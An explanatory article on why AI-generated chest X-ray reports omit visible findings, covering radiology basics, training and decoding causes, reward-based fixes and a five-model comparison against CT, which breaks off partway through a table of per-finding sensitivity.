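# Missed diagnoses in AI-generated chest X-ray reports: causes, measurement and testing before use

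## What a chest X-ray report contains and how a model writes one

A chest X-ray report generator is a model that writes the findings section of a radiology report, or the whole report, from one or more chest X-ray images. Most current generators are vision-language models (VLMs), which join an image encoder to a language model. They are in demand because chest X-rays are the most common imaging examination in medicine, many health systems are short of radiologists, and a usable first draft would save reading time.

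A draft report has an omission when it fails to mention a finding that is visible on the image, or denies that the finding is there. It can also contain a hallucination, which is a statement that the supplied image could not support, such as a comparison with an earlier X-ray the model never received. Omissions are harder to catch because a radiologist checking the draft can look for a nodule it reports, but has no prompt to look for one it never mentions.

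### The image and the report

An X-ray image shows how much of an X-ray beam passes through the body. Air lets most of the beam through and looks dark, while bone, muscle, blood and fluid absorb more of it and look whiter. Everything along the beam's path overlaps in one flat image, so the heart can hide the lung behind it.

For the standard frontal view, the patient stands and breathes in fully, and the X-ray beam passes from back to front (posteroanterior, or PA). A lateral view, taken from the side, shows much of the lung that the heart and diaphragm hide on the frontal view. US hospitals usually take both views; in the UK, the frontal view alone is standard unless a radiologist asks for more. Patients too ill to stand get a bedside film, taken while they sit or lie down, with the beam passing from front to back (anteroposterior, or AP). Bedside films are worse because the X-ray source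 is often about 40 inches from the plate instead of 72, which magnifies the heart and the mediastinum (the central compartment between the lungs), and because patients in pain often cannot breathe in fully (Khan, Al-Jahdali and colleagues, 2009, *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)*).

By convention, a frontal image appears as if the patient were facing the reader, so the patient's left is on the viewer's right. Reports always name the patient's side. A collapse at the base of the left lung therefore appears at the lower right of the image, and a report that places it in the right lung contains a laterality error.

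A report usually opens with the reason for the examination (the indication), the technique, and any earlier study the radiologist used for comparison. The findings section then describes what the image shows, both normal and abnormal. The impression ends the report by briefly stating what the findings probably mean and sometimes what to do next. Tanida, Müller and colleagues print a typical generated findings section in *Interactive and Explainable Region-guided Radiology Report Generation*, which includes the sentence "Mild to moderate left pleural effusion as well as adjacent left basal atelectasis." Much research on report generators, including theirs, covers only the findings section. Normal statements in that section also matter, because "No pneumothorax" lets the treating doctor rule out one dangerous explanation for breathlessness.

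### Terms for findings, and what a miss can cost

Five terms recur, and Bankier (2024), in *Fleischner Society glossary of terms for thoracic imaging*, defines each of them:

- Opacity: any area that looks whiter than it should, whatever the cause. The word describes an appearance and gives no diagnosis.
- Atelectasis: partial or complete collapse of lung tissue, which takes up less room and looks whiter than normal lung. Small areas often appear as lines running parallel to the diaphragm.
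- Consolidation: lung in which fluid or other material has replaced the air. Pneumonia is a common cause.
- Pleural effusion: excess fluid in the space between the lung and the chest wall. On an upright film a small effusion blunts the costophrenic angle, the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs.
- Pneumothorax: air in that same space, which lets part or all of the lung collapse. On an upright film it shows as a thin curved line at the lung's edge.

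Atelectasis, consolidation and effusion can all produce a white area at the bottom of a lung, and they often occur together, since a large effusion compresses the lung next to it. Two competent radiologists may well name the same shadow differently. Anyone grading generated reports has to decide beforehand whether "left basal opacity" counts as reporting an atelectasis.

The harm from a missed finding varies widely. Many small areas of atelectasis cause no symptoms. *Atelectasis* (Steinbach, 2025) lists low blood oxygen, pneumonia and, in severe cases, respiratory failure among the consequences of larger ones. The cause of the collapse can matter more than the collapse itself, since a tumor or mucus plug may be blocking the airway, or a breathing tube may have slipped into the wrong bronchus. A missed consolidation can delay treatment for pneumonia, and an effusion may be a sign of infection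 or cancer.

Pneumothorax leaves the least time to act. Damaged lung tissue can act as a one-way valve, so that air builds up with each breath, pushes the heart aside and reduces the blood returning to it. Forrester (2026), in *Tension Pneumothorax*, calls this state life-threatening. *Enhanced pneumothorax visualization in ICU patients using portable chest radiography* notes that patients on ventilators are at particular risk of rapid deterioration. These patients get bedside films. When a patient lies flat, the edge of the lung may no longer line up with the beam, and the line that marks a pneumothorax can disappear from the image.

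### Why the lung bases are hard to read

The lung base is the lowest part of each lung, above the diaphragm. The diaphragm is a dome, and the lung reaches down in front of and behind it. On a frontal view, the heart, the diaphragm and the organs below it partly hide the lung base. Loyola University Chicago's *Abdomen Films* shows a lesion at the right base that is evident on an abdominal X-ray but not on the chest X-ray.

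On a chest X-ray, part of the lung lies behind or in front of the heart, mediastinum and diaphragm. To measure how much, Bombiński, Szatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimation of lung regions on chest X-ray segmentation masks*, took CT scans of 55 healthy people and flattened each into a synthetic X-ray. Two radiologists then outlined the lungs in the usual way, along the visible edges of those structures. The outlines left out an average of 22.8% of the right lung's volume and 32.9% of the left's, and in one person more than half of the left lung. These figures include lung well above the bases. Lung outside the outlines can still be partly visible, because some of the beam gets through the heart and a dense area behind it can show as extra whiteness.

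The heart makes disease at the base of the left lung harder to see. Readers find disease partly by its effect on edges. The diaphragm's outline is visible only where it meets air-filled lung, so it vanishes when the lung next to it fills or collapses. Radiologists call this the silhouette sign. But Radiology Assistant's *Chest X-Ray* notes that on a lateral view, the front part of the left diaphragm has no visible outline even in healthy people, because the heart borders it there and has the same density as the tissue below. A missing edge there is therefore not a sign of disease. When the left lower lobe collapses, it moves inward and backward to lie behind the heart. *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part II)* describes a triangular opacity there that may show through the heart's shadow. *The missing hilum* reports that nearly half of all cases of atelectasis (lung collapse)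 are in the left lower lobe.

Shallow breathing can make healthy lung bases look diseased on an X-ray. Khan and colleagues show two films of one patient, taken minutes apart. The first has cloudy lung bases and a wide mediastinum, but the second, taken after a deeper breath, looks normal. A report generator would be wrong for some patients if it reported bibasal atelectasis on every poorly inflated film, and it would miss real collapse in others if it attributed all such haze to poor technique.

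Pleural fluid can also obscure disease in the lung beneath it. *Visualizing a Lung Opacity Behind Pleural Effusion Using Dynamic Chest Radiography* (Ichikawa and Yoshida, 2026) describes a 73-year-old man in intensive care whose portable film plainly showed a right effusion. CT also showed atelectasis or consolidation under the fluid, which the film outlined poorly. This is a single case, but the mechanism is general, and a report that mentioned only "right pleural effusion" would look complete despite missing the second finding.

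Human readers also miss disease at the lung bases and behind the heart. A teaching poster for radiologists by Cardoso, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) lists both among the predictable places for missed diagnoses. When there is a lateral view, it helps, because the vertebrae on it should look progressively darker down the spine. Whitening near the bottom is a reason to suspect disease in a lower lobe.

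### From image to sentences

Microsoft's MAIRA-2 is a convenient example of how a model writes a report, because Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) document each stage in *MAIRA-2*. Many other report generators follow the same basic steps, though they differ in size and detail.

Software first scales the X-ray to 518 by 518 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 37 rows of 37 patches, or 1,369. If the image spans about 40 cm of the patient, each patch covers roughly 1 cm and each pixel a little under 1 mm, so a thin line of atelectasis may be only a few pixels thick.

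An image encoder, a neural network with 87 million parameters, then turns each patch into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The encoder mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch behind the heart also reflects the patches around it. A smaller network, the adapter, converts these vectors into "visual tokens", which the language model can take as input. The language model has no access to the original pixels, so if the visual tokens contain no information about a finding, the model can report it only by guessing or by using the accompanying text.

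MAIRA-2 accepts the current frontal image and, where available, a lateral image, an earlier frontal image with its report, and the indication, technique and comparison sections. It combines these into one long input sequence. A model that receives an earlier report can copy a finding from it, which makes it harder to tell which findings came from the new image.

The language model, with about 7 billion parameters, writes the report one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the inputs and everything it has written so far. The software picks one, often the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole report is the product of these steps:

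p(report | inputs) = p(w₁ | inputs) × p(w₂ | w₁, inputs) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂, inputs) × …

Suppose the text so far is "The left lung base is". If the model gives "clear" a slightly higher probability than "partially", the software writes "clear", and every later token depends on that word. This basic procedure does not go back to correct words, and it does not require the model to write about each part of the chest before stopping. Training adjusts the model to make the radiologist's actual next token more probable. Most training reports consist largely of normal statements, so common normal sentences tend to get higher probabilities.

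An alternative is to choose explicitly which parts of the image to describe, as the 2023 system of Tanida and colleagues does. It first locates up to 29 anatomical regions. A classifier then selects the regions to describe, and a language model writes about each one separately. This makes the decision to leave something out easier to inspect, but a region that the detector fails to locate or the classifier rejects still gets no sentence.

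### The forms an omission can take

In an invented example, a 67-year-old woman has a bedside chest X-ray two days after coronary bypass surgery. It shows a triangular opacity behind the heart and no visible outline of the left diaphragm. The radiologist writes "Left lower lobe atelectasis." A generated report could lose this finding in at least five ways.

| Form | What the generated report contains | Likely effect on the reader |
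|---|---|---|
| Unmentioned | "The right lung is clear. Sternal wires are intact." | Assumes the left lung was unremarkable |
| Denied | "Both lungs are clear." | Crosses lung collapse off the list |
| Hedged | "Assessment of the left base is limited." | Learns that the film is poor, not that it is abnormal |
| Wrong side | "Right basal atelectasis." | Examines or treats the wrong lung |
| Wrong level | "Atelectasis in the left upper lung." | Looks for a different collapse, with different causes |

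The first two directly meet the definition of omission. A report that gives the wrong side contains two errors, because it leaves out the collapse on the left and adds one on the right that does not exist. A report that gives the wrong level also contains two errors, for the same reason. Both reports contain the word "atelectasis", so a check that only searches for the term would count them as correct.

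Deciding whether a hedged sentence counts as an omission takes more judgment. "Left basal opacity, atelectasis or pneumonia" is acceptable for a bedside film because it makes clear that there is an abnormality and leaves only its cause uncertain. The hedge in the table doesn't make clear that there is any abnormality. A workable rule is to count a hedged sentence as an omission when a doctor reading it would not know that the radiologist had seen an abnormality.

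Lower-lobe atelectasis is common after bypass surgery and generally clears within days, so leaving it out of the report may not harm this patient. The omission could be harmful if the opacity were an early pneumonia. Some collapse shows up only on CT. An X-ray report that leaves it out has missed disease but has not omitted a finding visible on the X-ray, so an evaluation that uses CT as its reference standard (what it checks the reports against) should count those cases separately.

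### Datasets, sensitivity and specificity

Five public collections of images and reports come up repeatedly in this field.

- MIMIC-CXR comes from a Boston hospital and is the usual training set and benchmark. In the test portion that Bannur and colleagues used, only 45% of examples had a lateral view, while 89% had an earlier study.
- IU X-ray, also known as OpenI, is a small collection from Indiana University. The MAIRA-2 team kept its 3,306 usable studies out of training entirely and tested on them as an outside source.
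- CheXpert Plus, from Stanford, adds the report text to an older and widely used image collection.
- PadChest-GR, from Spain, links individual sentences to boxes that mark where on the image each finding lies.
- ReXGradient gathers studies and reports from several US health systems.

Sensitivity is the share of cases with a finding that are reported as having it, and specificity is the share of cases without it that are reported as free of it. The review *Advancement in pleura effusion diagnosis* gives counts from a 1984 study of X-rays taken with the patient lying on one side. Readers reported 38 of 43 effusions, a sensitivity of 88%, and cleared 68 of the 69 cases without one, a specificity of 99%. A 1987 study in the same review found a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 70% for X-rays taken with the patient lying on their back. The type of X-ray can change both numbers a good deal,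 even for human readers.

When a generated report is scored, a finding it doesn't mention has to count as a negative, so omitting an effusion that is present lowers sensitivity just as denying it does. Overall accuracy can hide these misses. If 5 films in 100 show an effusion, a generator that never reports one matches the reference standard 95% of the time, with a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

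## Why models leave findings out of fluent reports

Research on report generators points to five causes of omissions: a training loss that weighs every word equally, training text made up mostly of sentences that describe normal findings, images shrunk to a lower resolution, findings missing from the training reports, and findings that usually occur together. Radiologists have directly measured how often the training reports miss findings. The evidence for the other four causes is less direct and comes from arithmetic or from how a system's scores change when researchers alter one part of it.

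Most of these scores compare lists of findings. Software such as CheXbert labels 14 observations as present or absent in both the original report and the generated one, and the original serves as the reference standard. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of the original report's findings that also appear in the generated one. Precision is the share of the generated report's findings that also appear in the original, so false alarms lower it. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity). Micro F1 pools all findings, so common ones dominate it, while macro F1 gives a rare finding as much weight as a common one.

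### A loss that weighs every token alike

The training loss measures how improbable the model found the radiologist's actual tokens. Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026), in *REVA-PO*, write the standard loss as

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, q), summed over t = 1 to T

Here q is the image with its instructions, yₜ is the t-th token of the radiologist's report, and T is the number of tokens in the report. Training adjusts the model to reduce L.

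Every token has the same weight, 1/T. If the model splits its probability evenly between "left" and "right", that token adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the sum. An even split between "seen" and "noted" adds the same amount, although only confusing "left" with "right" would put a collapse in the wrong lung.

A model that gave every token its true probability would have the lowest possible loss and would estimate the chance of each finding as well as the image allows, so the formula doesn't favor omissions by itself. But real models have limited capacity and training time, and learning stock phrases lowers the loss quickly because those phrases fill most of each report. In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested how unevenly reports carry diagnostic content. They hid a tenth of the tokens in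 10,000 generated reports and ran CheXbert again. The label-change rate was 32.7% when they hid the tokens with the most influence on CheXbert, about twice the 16.4% for random tokens.

A model's loss can reveal little about the clinical content of its reports. In a small experiment described in *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention*, Muñiz-De-León, Rosales-de-Golferichs and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of one generator on 8,000 studies each. Two versions used outlines of the lungs and heart to guide the model's attention. The three loss curves were indistinguishable, but micro F1 was 0.170 for the unguided version and 0.316 for the better of the two guided versions.

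*Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a system that still learns to write reports with token-level loss, and has a separate task for classifying disease. Other researchers give some words or sentences more weight in training. *SURE-Med* (2025) starts with weights of 1.5 or 2 for sentences that name less common diseases and 1 for the rest. *Weighting What Matters* (2026) gives more weight to words for disease and severity in eye reports, and *HERO* (2026) does so for rare diagnostic words during reinforcement learning.

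The best-documented effect of token weighting on chest X-ray reports is modest. When Lu and colleagues added token weights to a system that already used reinforcement learning, precision rose from 0.503 to 0.519, which means fewer false alarms, but sensitivity stayed at 0.576, so the system missed as many findings as before.

### Why the likeliest sentence is often a normal one

Normal findings are so common in some datasets that detecting disease does little to improve a model's score. *RadMatch* (2026) compares ten models with a fixed report that describes every patient as normal. On the IU X-ray dataset, the fixed report averaged 0.38 errors per case, and no model did statistically significantly better.

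Bayes' rule shows what this does to rare findings. Suppose the appearance of an image is ten times likelier when a finding is present than when it is absent, and that a share π of such patients have the finding. Then

odds after the image = 10 × π / (1 − π)

probability after the image = odds / (1 + odds)

For a finding that 30% of patients have, the odds start at 0.43 and rise to 4.3, which is a probability of 81%. The same strength of evidence leads elsewhere when the finding is rarer:

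| Frequency before the image | Probability after the image | Likelier statement | Decision at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 81% | Present | Report it |
| 2% | 17% | Absent | Report it |
| 0.1% | 1% | Absent | Leave it out |

A decoder that picks the most likely sentence reports both of the rarer findings as absent. For the probability of the finding with 2% prevalence to exceed 50%, the image evidence would have to be more than 49 times as likely in patients with the finding as in those without it. For the finding with 0.1% prevalence, that ratio would have to exceed 999.

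The probabilities here are correct. At 17%, "no" is the right answer five times in six. The problem is the decision rule, because it ignores what each mistake costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Reporting a finding that has probability p costs (1 − p) × F on average, and leaving it out costs p × M. Reporting is therefore the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times worse than a false alarm, a report should mention any finding whose probability is above 1/20, or 5%. A finding with a 2% probability would be left out. If a miss is about 100 times worse, which is plausible for a condition that kills within hours but not for a thin band of atelectasis, the threshold drops to about 1%. The report should then mention the 2% finding, but a 0.1% finding would still fall short. The right threshold differs from finding to finding, and a model that picks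 the most likely sentence doesn't take that into account.

A model can also omit a finding because the probability of disease is split among several ways of describing it. Suppose a model puts 60% on disease at the left base, split evenly between "atelectasis", "opacity", "consolidation" and "volume loss", and 40% on "The left base is clear." Each abnormal wording has 15%, so a decoder that picks the most probable whole sentence writes the normal one, even though the model gives disease a higher probability overall.

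The arithmetic implies that generators will miss rare findings more often than common ones. The clearest measurement comes from chest CT, where reports are scarcer than for X-rays and the problem is probably worse. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, 2026) grouped findings by frequency and tested four existing generators. Their sensitivity was 0.187 to 0.300 for the most common quarter of findings and 0 to 0.088 for the rarest quarter.

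Maye-Lasserre and colleagues tried separating detection from writing, and their results suggest that models don't leave out rare findings simply because they are harder to see. A classifier, trained with extra weight on rare findings, first decides which of 18 findings are present. The system then retrieves similar past reports, and a language model writes the new one. Sensitivity was 0.628 for the rarest quarter of findings and 0.622 for the most common. The system also uses a different image encoder from the older generators, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two steps, but those scans evidently contained enough information to find rare disease.

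A classifier helps with X-rays too. Guo and colleagues added its positive labels to the generator's input, and sensitivity rose from 0.353 to 0.431. But the labels don't include which side a finding is on. In one of their examples, adding the label led the generator to report a consolidation it had previously missed, but in the left lower lung instead of the right. Further training corrected the side.

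A model can also detect a finding and then leave it out of the report. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIVE, a generator that examines selected regions, writes notes on them, and then composes the report. In 100 cases, the notes contained 449 positive or uncertain findings, and the reports left out 23 of them (5.1%), including five of pneumonia and two of atelectasis. In a separate sample of 100, ARIVE's reports missed 28.7% of the observations in the radiologists' reports. Most of its omissions therefore seem to happen before it composes the report.

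### Training on clinical scores

Reinforcement learning trains the model on a score for the whole report instead of the probability it assigns to each of the radiologist's words. In the version Lu and colleagues use, the model writes eight reports for each image. CheXbert labels each one, and the reward is the F1 between those labels and the labels for the radiologist's report. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens of above-average reports more probable and those of below-average reports less probable. A fluent report that leaves out an effusion the radiologist reported therefore scores lower than an otherwise identical one that includes it.

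Reinforcement learning with a CheXbert-based reward raised sensitivity on MIMIC-CXR from 0.386 to 0.576 and precision from 0.441 to 0.519. Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate the gain. The researchers kept the language model frozen during ordinary training but unfroze it for reinforcement learning, so more of the system could adapt. They also used CheXbert for both the reward and the test, which favors a model that has learned CheXbert's labeling patterns.

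The ARIVE results are better evidence because Huang and colleagues held the earlier training fixed and also used GREEN, a score that was not part of the reward. GREEN weighs matched findings against clinically significant errors. Reinforcement learning raised micro F1 from 0.550 to 0.603 and GREEN from 0.320 to 0.360.

One study used a reward that gave extra weight to rare findings. On a set of 142 abnormal studies, removing that weight lowered macro F1 from 0.444 to 0.400 and left micro F1 at 0.505. The set is small, but this is what one would expect if the weighting helped mainly with uncommon disease.

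The reward used in training affects both the findings a model reports and how it words them. Guo and colleagues rewarded BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences two reports share, and sensitivity rose only from 0.431 to 0.455. Lu and colleagues rewarded only clinical accuracy, measured by F1, and their reports matched the reference wording poorly, with a BLEU-4 of 0.046. Adding a small reward for wording in a later phase raised BLEU-4 to 0.097 without reducing F1.

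### Detail lost when the image shrinks

A full-size chest X-ray has millions of pixels, and most generators shrink it before processing it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give 256 by 256 pixels as a typical size in *Seeing What Matters*, and Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used 224 by 224 in *A Disease-Aware Dual-Stage Framework for Chest X-ray Report Generation*. If an image 224 pixels wide spans 40 cm, each pixel covers about 1.8 mm. A line of atelectasis 1 mm thick fills just over half a pixel's width, and averaging it with the surrounding lung removes almost half its contrast.

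Shrinking an X-ray image destroys detail, but it is less clear how many omissions this causes. Li and colleagues ran their generator at 384 and at 1,024 pixels. The higher resolution barely changed RadGraph F1, which compares two reports' findings, locations and the links between them. The score rose from 0.319 to 0.320, while the time per case rose from 2.3 to 10 seconds.

Adding detail selectively worked better. The full system uses a small image for an overview, picks five places that seem worth a closer look, crops them from a version of up to 1,920 pixels, and merges the detail back into the overview. RadGraph F1 rose to 0.346 at 2.7 seconds per case. Part of the gain may come from the added network that merges the detail, because randomly chosen crops also raised ROUGE, a word-overlap score, from 0.350 to 0.360. The full system reached 0.380.

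This design can miss faint disease because the system chooses its crops from the shrunken image, so a lesion that disappeared in the shrinking can't influence the choice. The five crops also cover at most a fifth of the largest image. The published scores combine all findings, so it is only an inference that higher resolution helps the system report thin lines and small nodules in particular.

### Findings missing from the training reports

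A generator can also learn omissions from radiologists' reports. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), two board-certified radiologists re-read images from the CheXpert collection and marked three findings. The researchers counted a finding as present if either radiologist thought it definite or probable. When cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) was present by this standard, up to 43.8% of the original reports did not mention it. Accepting either reader's opinion inflates this figure by including borderline cases, but no other cause of omissions has such direct evidence.

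Radiologists often have good reasons to leave a visible finding out of a report. Muñiz-De-León and colleagues point out that the patient's history may make the finding irrelevant. A model that receives only the image can learn to omit such findings but can't learn why the radiologist omitted them. If reports mentioned a visibly enlarged heart 56% of the time, a model that had learned this rate perfectly would give a mention a probability of only 56%. If the heart were only mildly enlarged, the model would probably be more likely to omit the finding than to mention it.

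When a report doesn't mention a finding, the reason is also unclear. *CLEAR* (2025) notes that radiologists often don't state negative findings, so an unmentioned finding may be absent, unimportant or overlooked, and using "unmentioned" as a training label adds errors. In that project, radiologists judge whether each condition is present and record separately whether the report mentions it. Positive-unlabeled training instead uses existing reports, treating a mention as evidence that a finding is present and the lack of a mention as unknown.

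Reinforcement learning on clinical scores does not fix this problem and may make it worse. The reward comes from comparing the generated report with the radiologist's original. If the radiologist left out an enlarged heart and the generated report correctly includes it, the comparison counts the finding as a false alarm and the reward falls.

### Findings that stand in for one another

Effusion and atelectasis often occur together, so a model that has just written "left pleural effusion" assigns a higher probability to "adjacent atelectasis", whatever the lung looks like.

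An invented example shows how this produces omissions. Suppose 60% of training reports that mention an effusion also mention atelectasis, compared with 10% of those that don't, and a shadow at the lung base is five times as likely when atelectasis is present as when it is absent. If a scan shows both the shadow and an effusion, the probability of atelectasis is 88%. If it shows the shadow alone, the probability is only 36%, so the most likely sentence leaves atelectasis out. This puts patients at risk when they have a disease without the findings that usually accompany it.

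This cause is mostly inferred from how the models work. It fits with experiments in which models answer questions about an image they never received, but those experiments don't show how many omissions it explains. The usual remedy is to make the model use evidence from each part of the chest.

Tanida and colleagues' region-by-region generator reached a sensitivity of 0.617 on five common findings. The best earlier model without reinforcement learning reached 0.411, at almost the same precision (0.491 against 0.489). However, the two models differ in many other ways, and the region-by-region generator tends to describe more regions than the radiologist did, which gives it more chances to mention a finding.

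Huang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison and found a smaller benefit. They trained one model to write reports directly, another to reason in text first, and a third to reason while examining image crops of each region. The models' micro F1 scores were 0.537, 0.545 and 0.550, respectively. GREEN, a score that penalizes serious errors, fell from 0.335 for direct writing to 0.320 for reasoning with crops. Region-by-region reasoning reduced serious errors only when reinforcement learning followed it.

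Muñiz-De-León and colleagues tested anatomy-guided attention, which gives extra weight to image patches inside the lungs and heart. It nearly doubled micro F1 in the 8,000-study experiment. When trained on the full set of about 146,000 studies, the guided model reached only 0.323, against 0.581 for MAIRA-2, which is much larger and has more inputs. The study had no unguided model at full scale for comparison, so the guidance may only speed up early learning, as the researchers acknowledge. The guidance covers lung behind the heart but offers little for the deepest part of the lung bases, which is hidden below the dome of the diaphragm and lies mostly outside the lung and heart outlines.

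### Where fewer misses cost more false alarms

Lowering the reporting threshold always adds false alarms. At the 5% threshold, five of every six reports of the 2% finding in the table above would be wrong. Better detection can reduce both misses and false alarms, so the two numbers have to be considered together.

Three of the remedies have results on CheXpert Plus, with the same division of the data as MambaXray-VL, a strong generator from 2025:

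| System | Main remedy | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaXray-VL | Baseline | 0.377 | 0.319 |
| Wu and colleagues | Disease classification and a similar past report | 0.394 | 0.356 |
| Li and colleagues | High-resolution patches | 0.420 | 0.368 |
| Lu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on clinical F1 | 0.371 | 0.387 |

The systems also differ in size and language model, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of each remedy. The system trained with reinforcement learning had the highest sensitivity and the lowest precision. All four systems missed more than 60% of the findings in the original reports.

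Sensitivity can rise much more for each point of precision lost. Tanida and colleagues reprint results for a 2021 model in which one clinical reward raised sensitivity from 0.411 to 0.732 while precision fell from 0.489 to 0.463. A different reward raised sensitivity to 0.651 and precision to 0.503. In chest CT, the separate classifier of Maye-Lasserre and colleagues raised overall sensitivity to 0.646, from at most 0.166 for the older generators. Its precision was 0.405, lower than that of the most precise older generator (0.493) but higher than that of the other three. Either loss of precision would be worthwhile if a miss were 19 times worse than a false alarm.

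In other comparisons, a small gain in coverage comes with many more unsupported observations, which looks like a poor trade-off. Huang and colleagues compared ARIVE with Qwen3.5, a large general-purpose model, on 100 cases. Qwen3.5 covered 73.0% of the observations in the radiologists' reports and ARIVE covered 71.3%, a difference of about seven observations. But Qwen3.5 also made 216 observations that the radiologists' reports did not support, compared with 66 for ARIVE. Yet a radiologist who graded the reports without knowing their source gave the two models similar average scores, 3.51 and 3.47 out of 5. Some of the unsupported observations may have been real findings that the original reports left out.

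## How often current systems miss findings

Published error rates for report generators range from about one report in twenty to more than half. The rates vary partly because some models are much worse than others, and partly because researchers differ in what they count as an error and what they check the reports against. For example, if the reference standard is the radiologist's original report, a finding that the radiologist left out can't count as missed.

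### Five models and 478 emergency patients

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* by choosing patients who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. The 478 adults came to the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul with fever or respiratory symptoms between January 2022 and April 2025. Their median age was 67 and only 16% had a normal CT scan, so they probably had more findings to miss than most groups of patients who get a chest X-ray.

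Lim and colleagues ran five models on each X-ray: AIRead from the Korean company Soombit.ai, Lingshu from Alibaba, MAIRA-2 from Microsoft, MedGemma from Google DeepMind, and MedVersa from Harvard. Each model received only one frontal image, which put MAIRA-2 at a disadvantage because it can use additional inputs. They tested a small version of MedGemma, with 4 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Lingshu. In a pilot test, Lingshu's 32-billion-parameter version performed about the same as the smaller one.

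Three thoracic radiologists then graded the five generated reports and the original report for each patient, in random order and without knowing which was which. Each source received 1,434 grades. The radiologists could see the X-ray, but the CT review took place only after they had finished, so their grades reflect their own reading of the X-ray.

Their main scale was RADPEER, which the American College of Radiology developed so that radiologists could review each other's work:

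- 1: the reviewer agrees with the report.
- 2: the report contains a miss, but an understandable one.
- 3: the report contains an unacceptable miss.

Grades 2 and 3 also carry a letter, "a" if the miss is unlikely to matter clinically and "b" if it is likely to. The worst grade is 3b. It applies to the whole report, so a 3b rate doesn't show which findings a model tends to miss.

| Source | Median words | 3b | 2b or 3b | Good or excellent clarity | Hallucination |
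|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 10 | 5.3% | 20.3% | 82.9% | 0.3% |
| Original radiologists | 5 | 13.9% | 30.3% | 78.1% | 0.1% |
| MedGemma | 275 | 16.8% | 27.9% | 69.7% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 24.5% | 36.8% | 78.4% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 46 | 25.9% | 38.4% | 88.4% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 32 | 43.0% | 57.1% | 88.0% | 11.0% |

Lingshu had the highest rate of unacceptable misses and nearly the highest score for clarity. Its report for a 26-year-old man with chest pain left out a large right pneumothorax. MedGemma reported the pneumothorax but described the compressed lung as a possible mass, infection, fluid or consolidation. MedGemma's long, list-like reports got the lowest clarity scores, but also fewer 3b grades than any other model's except AIRead's. A report that lists many possibilities is more likely to include the right one, and Lim and colleagues suspect that RADPEER scoring favors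 such reports.

The clarity scores are weak evidence on their own because all three graders agreed on only 49% of reports, slightly less than chance would produce, and one grader consistently gave MedGemma lower scores. Still, a reader who trusted Lingshu's reports because they were well written would have been badly misled.

The graders agreed more often on 3b grades, but still on only 69% of reports. The published counts and agreement rates imply that all three gave a 3b to at most three of AIRead's 478 reports and to at least 82 of Lingshu's. Most of AIRead's 3b grades therefore came from one grader without the support of the other two, while all three agreed on a good part of Lingshu's failures.

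Some models did much worse on older patients. MAIRA-2's 3b rate was 17.0% for patients under 65 and 30.7% for older ones, while AIRead's rose only from 4.8% to 5.7%. A hospital with many elderly patients could see considerably more misses from MAIRA-2 than its overall rate would suggest.

### Did AIRead really beat the radiologists?

AIRead's 3b rate was well under half that of the original reports. At least one of the study's authors works for Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead but none of the other four models. AIRead was also trained on similar data, about 14 million X-rays with reports from 11 large Korean hospitals and from hospitals and clinics in the United States. Its reports resemble the concise Korean style, which the graders may have preferred.

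The original reports also probably left out findings that the radiologists saw. The reports had a median length of five words and mentioned only 16 of the 75 enlarged hearts that CT confirmed, while the reports from each of the five models mentioned at least 52. Radiologists can presumably recognize an enlarged heart, so they probably often thought it not worth mentioning in an emergency report.

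A strike by Korean trainee doctors explains little of the gap between the radiologists and AIRead. The strike began in March 2024, and board-certified radiologists had to cover the emergency department on top of their usual duties. Lim and colleagues warn that this may have made the radiologists look worse than they are, but only 120 of the 478 X-rays come from the strike period. On the other 358, read before the strike and mainly by residents, the radiologists' 3b rate was 13.3% and AIRead's was 5.6%. Some radiologists may also have finalized their reports after seeing the CT scan, which would bias the comparison in the radiologists' favor.

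AIRead's lead over the other four models is too large for these problems to explain, at least for patients like these. Its lead over radiologists is less certain. A test at a hospital outside Korea, with graders who have no link to the company, would be much more convincing. The company offers AIRead for research only, and no regulator had cleared it for clinical use.

The reason for AIRead's low miss rate is also unclear. Its image encoder first locates suspicious regions and assigns them to 61 categories of finding, and the language model then writes the report from that output. This design resembles the separate classifiers that improved sensitivity in other systems. But AIRead was also trained on far more data than MAIRA-2 (about 510,000 image–report pairs) or MedVersa (about 122,000 chest X-rays).

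### Misses by finding, checked against CT

Lim and colleagues also reviewed the CT scans for 15 findings and used software to check whether each report mentioned them. For seven of these findings, the table shows how many cases each source reported, with sensitivity in brackets.

| Finding (cases on CT) | Radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma | MAIRA-2 | MedVersa | Lingshu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
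| Lung opacity (257) | 156 (61%) | 200 (78%) | 197 (77%) | 132 (51%) | 101 (39%) | 42 (16%) |
| Pleural effusion (202) | 87 (43%) | 138 (68%) | 145 (72%) | 88 (44%) | 97 (48%) | 43 (21%) |
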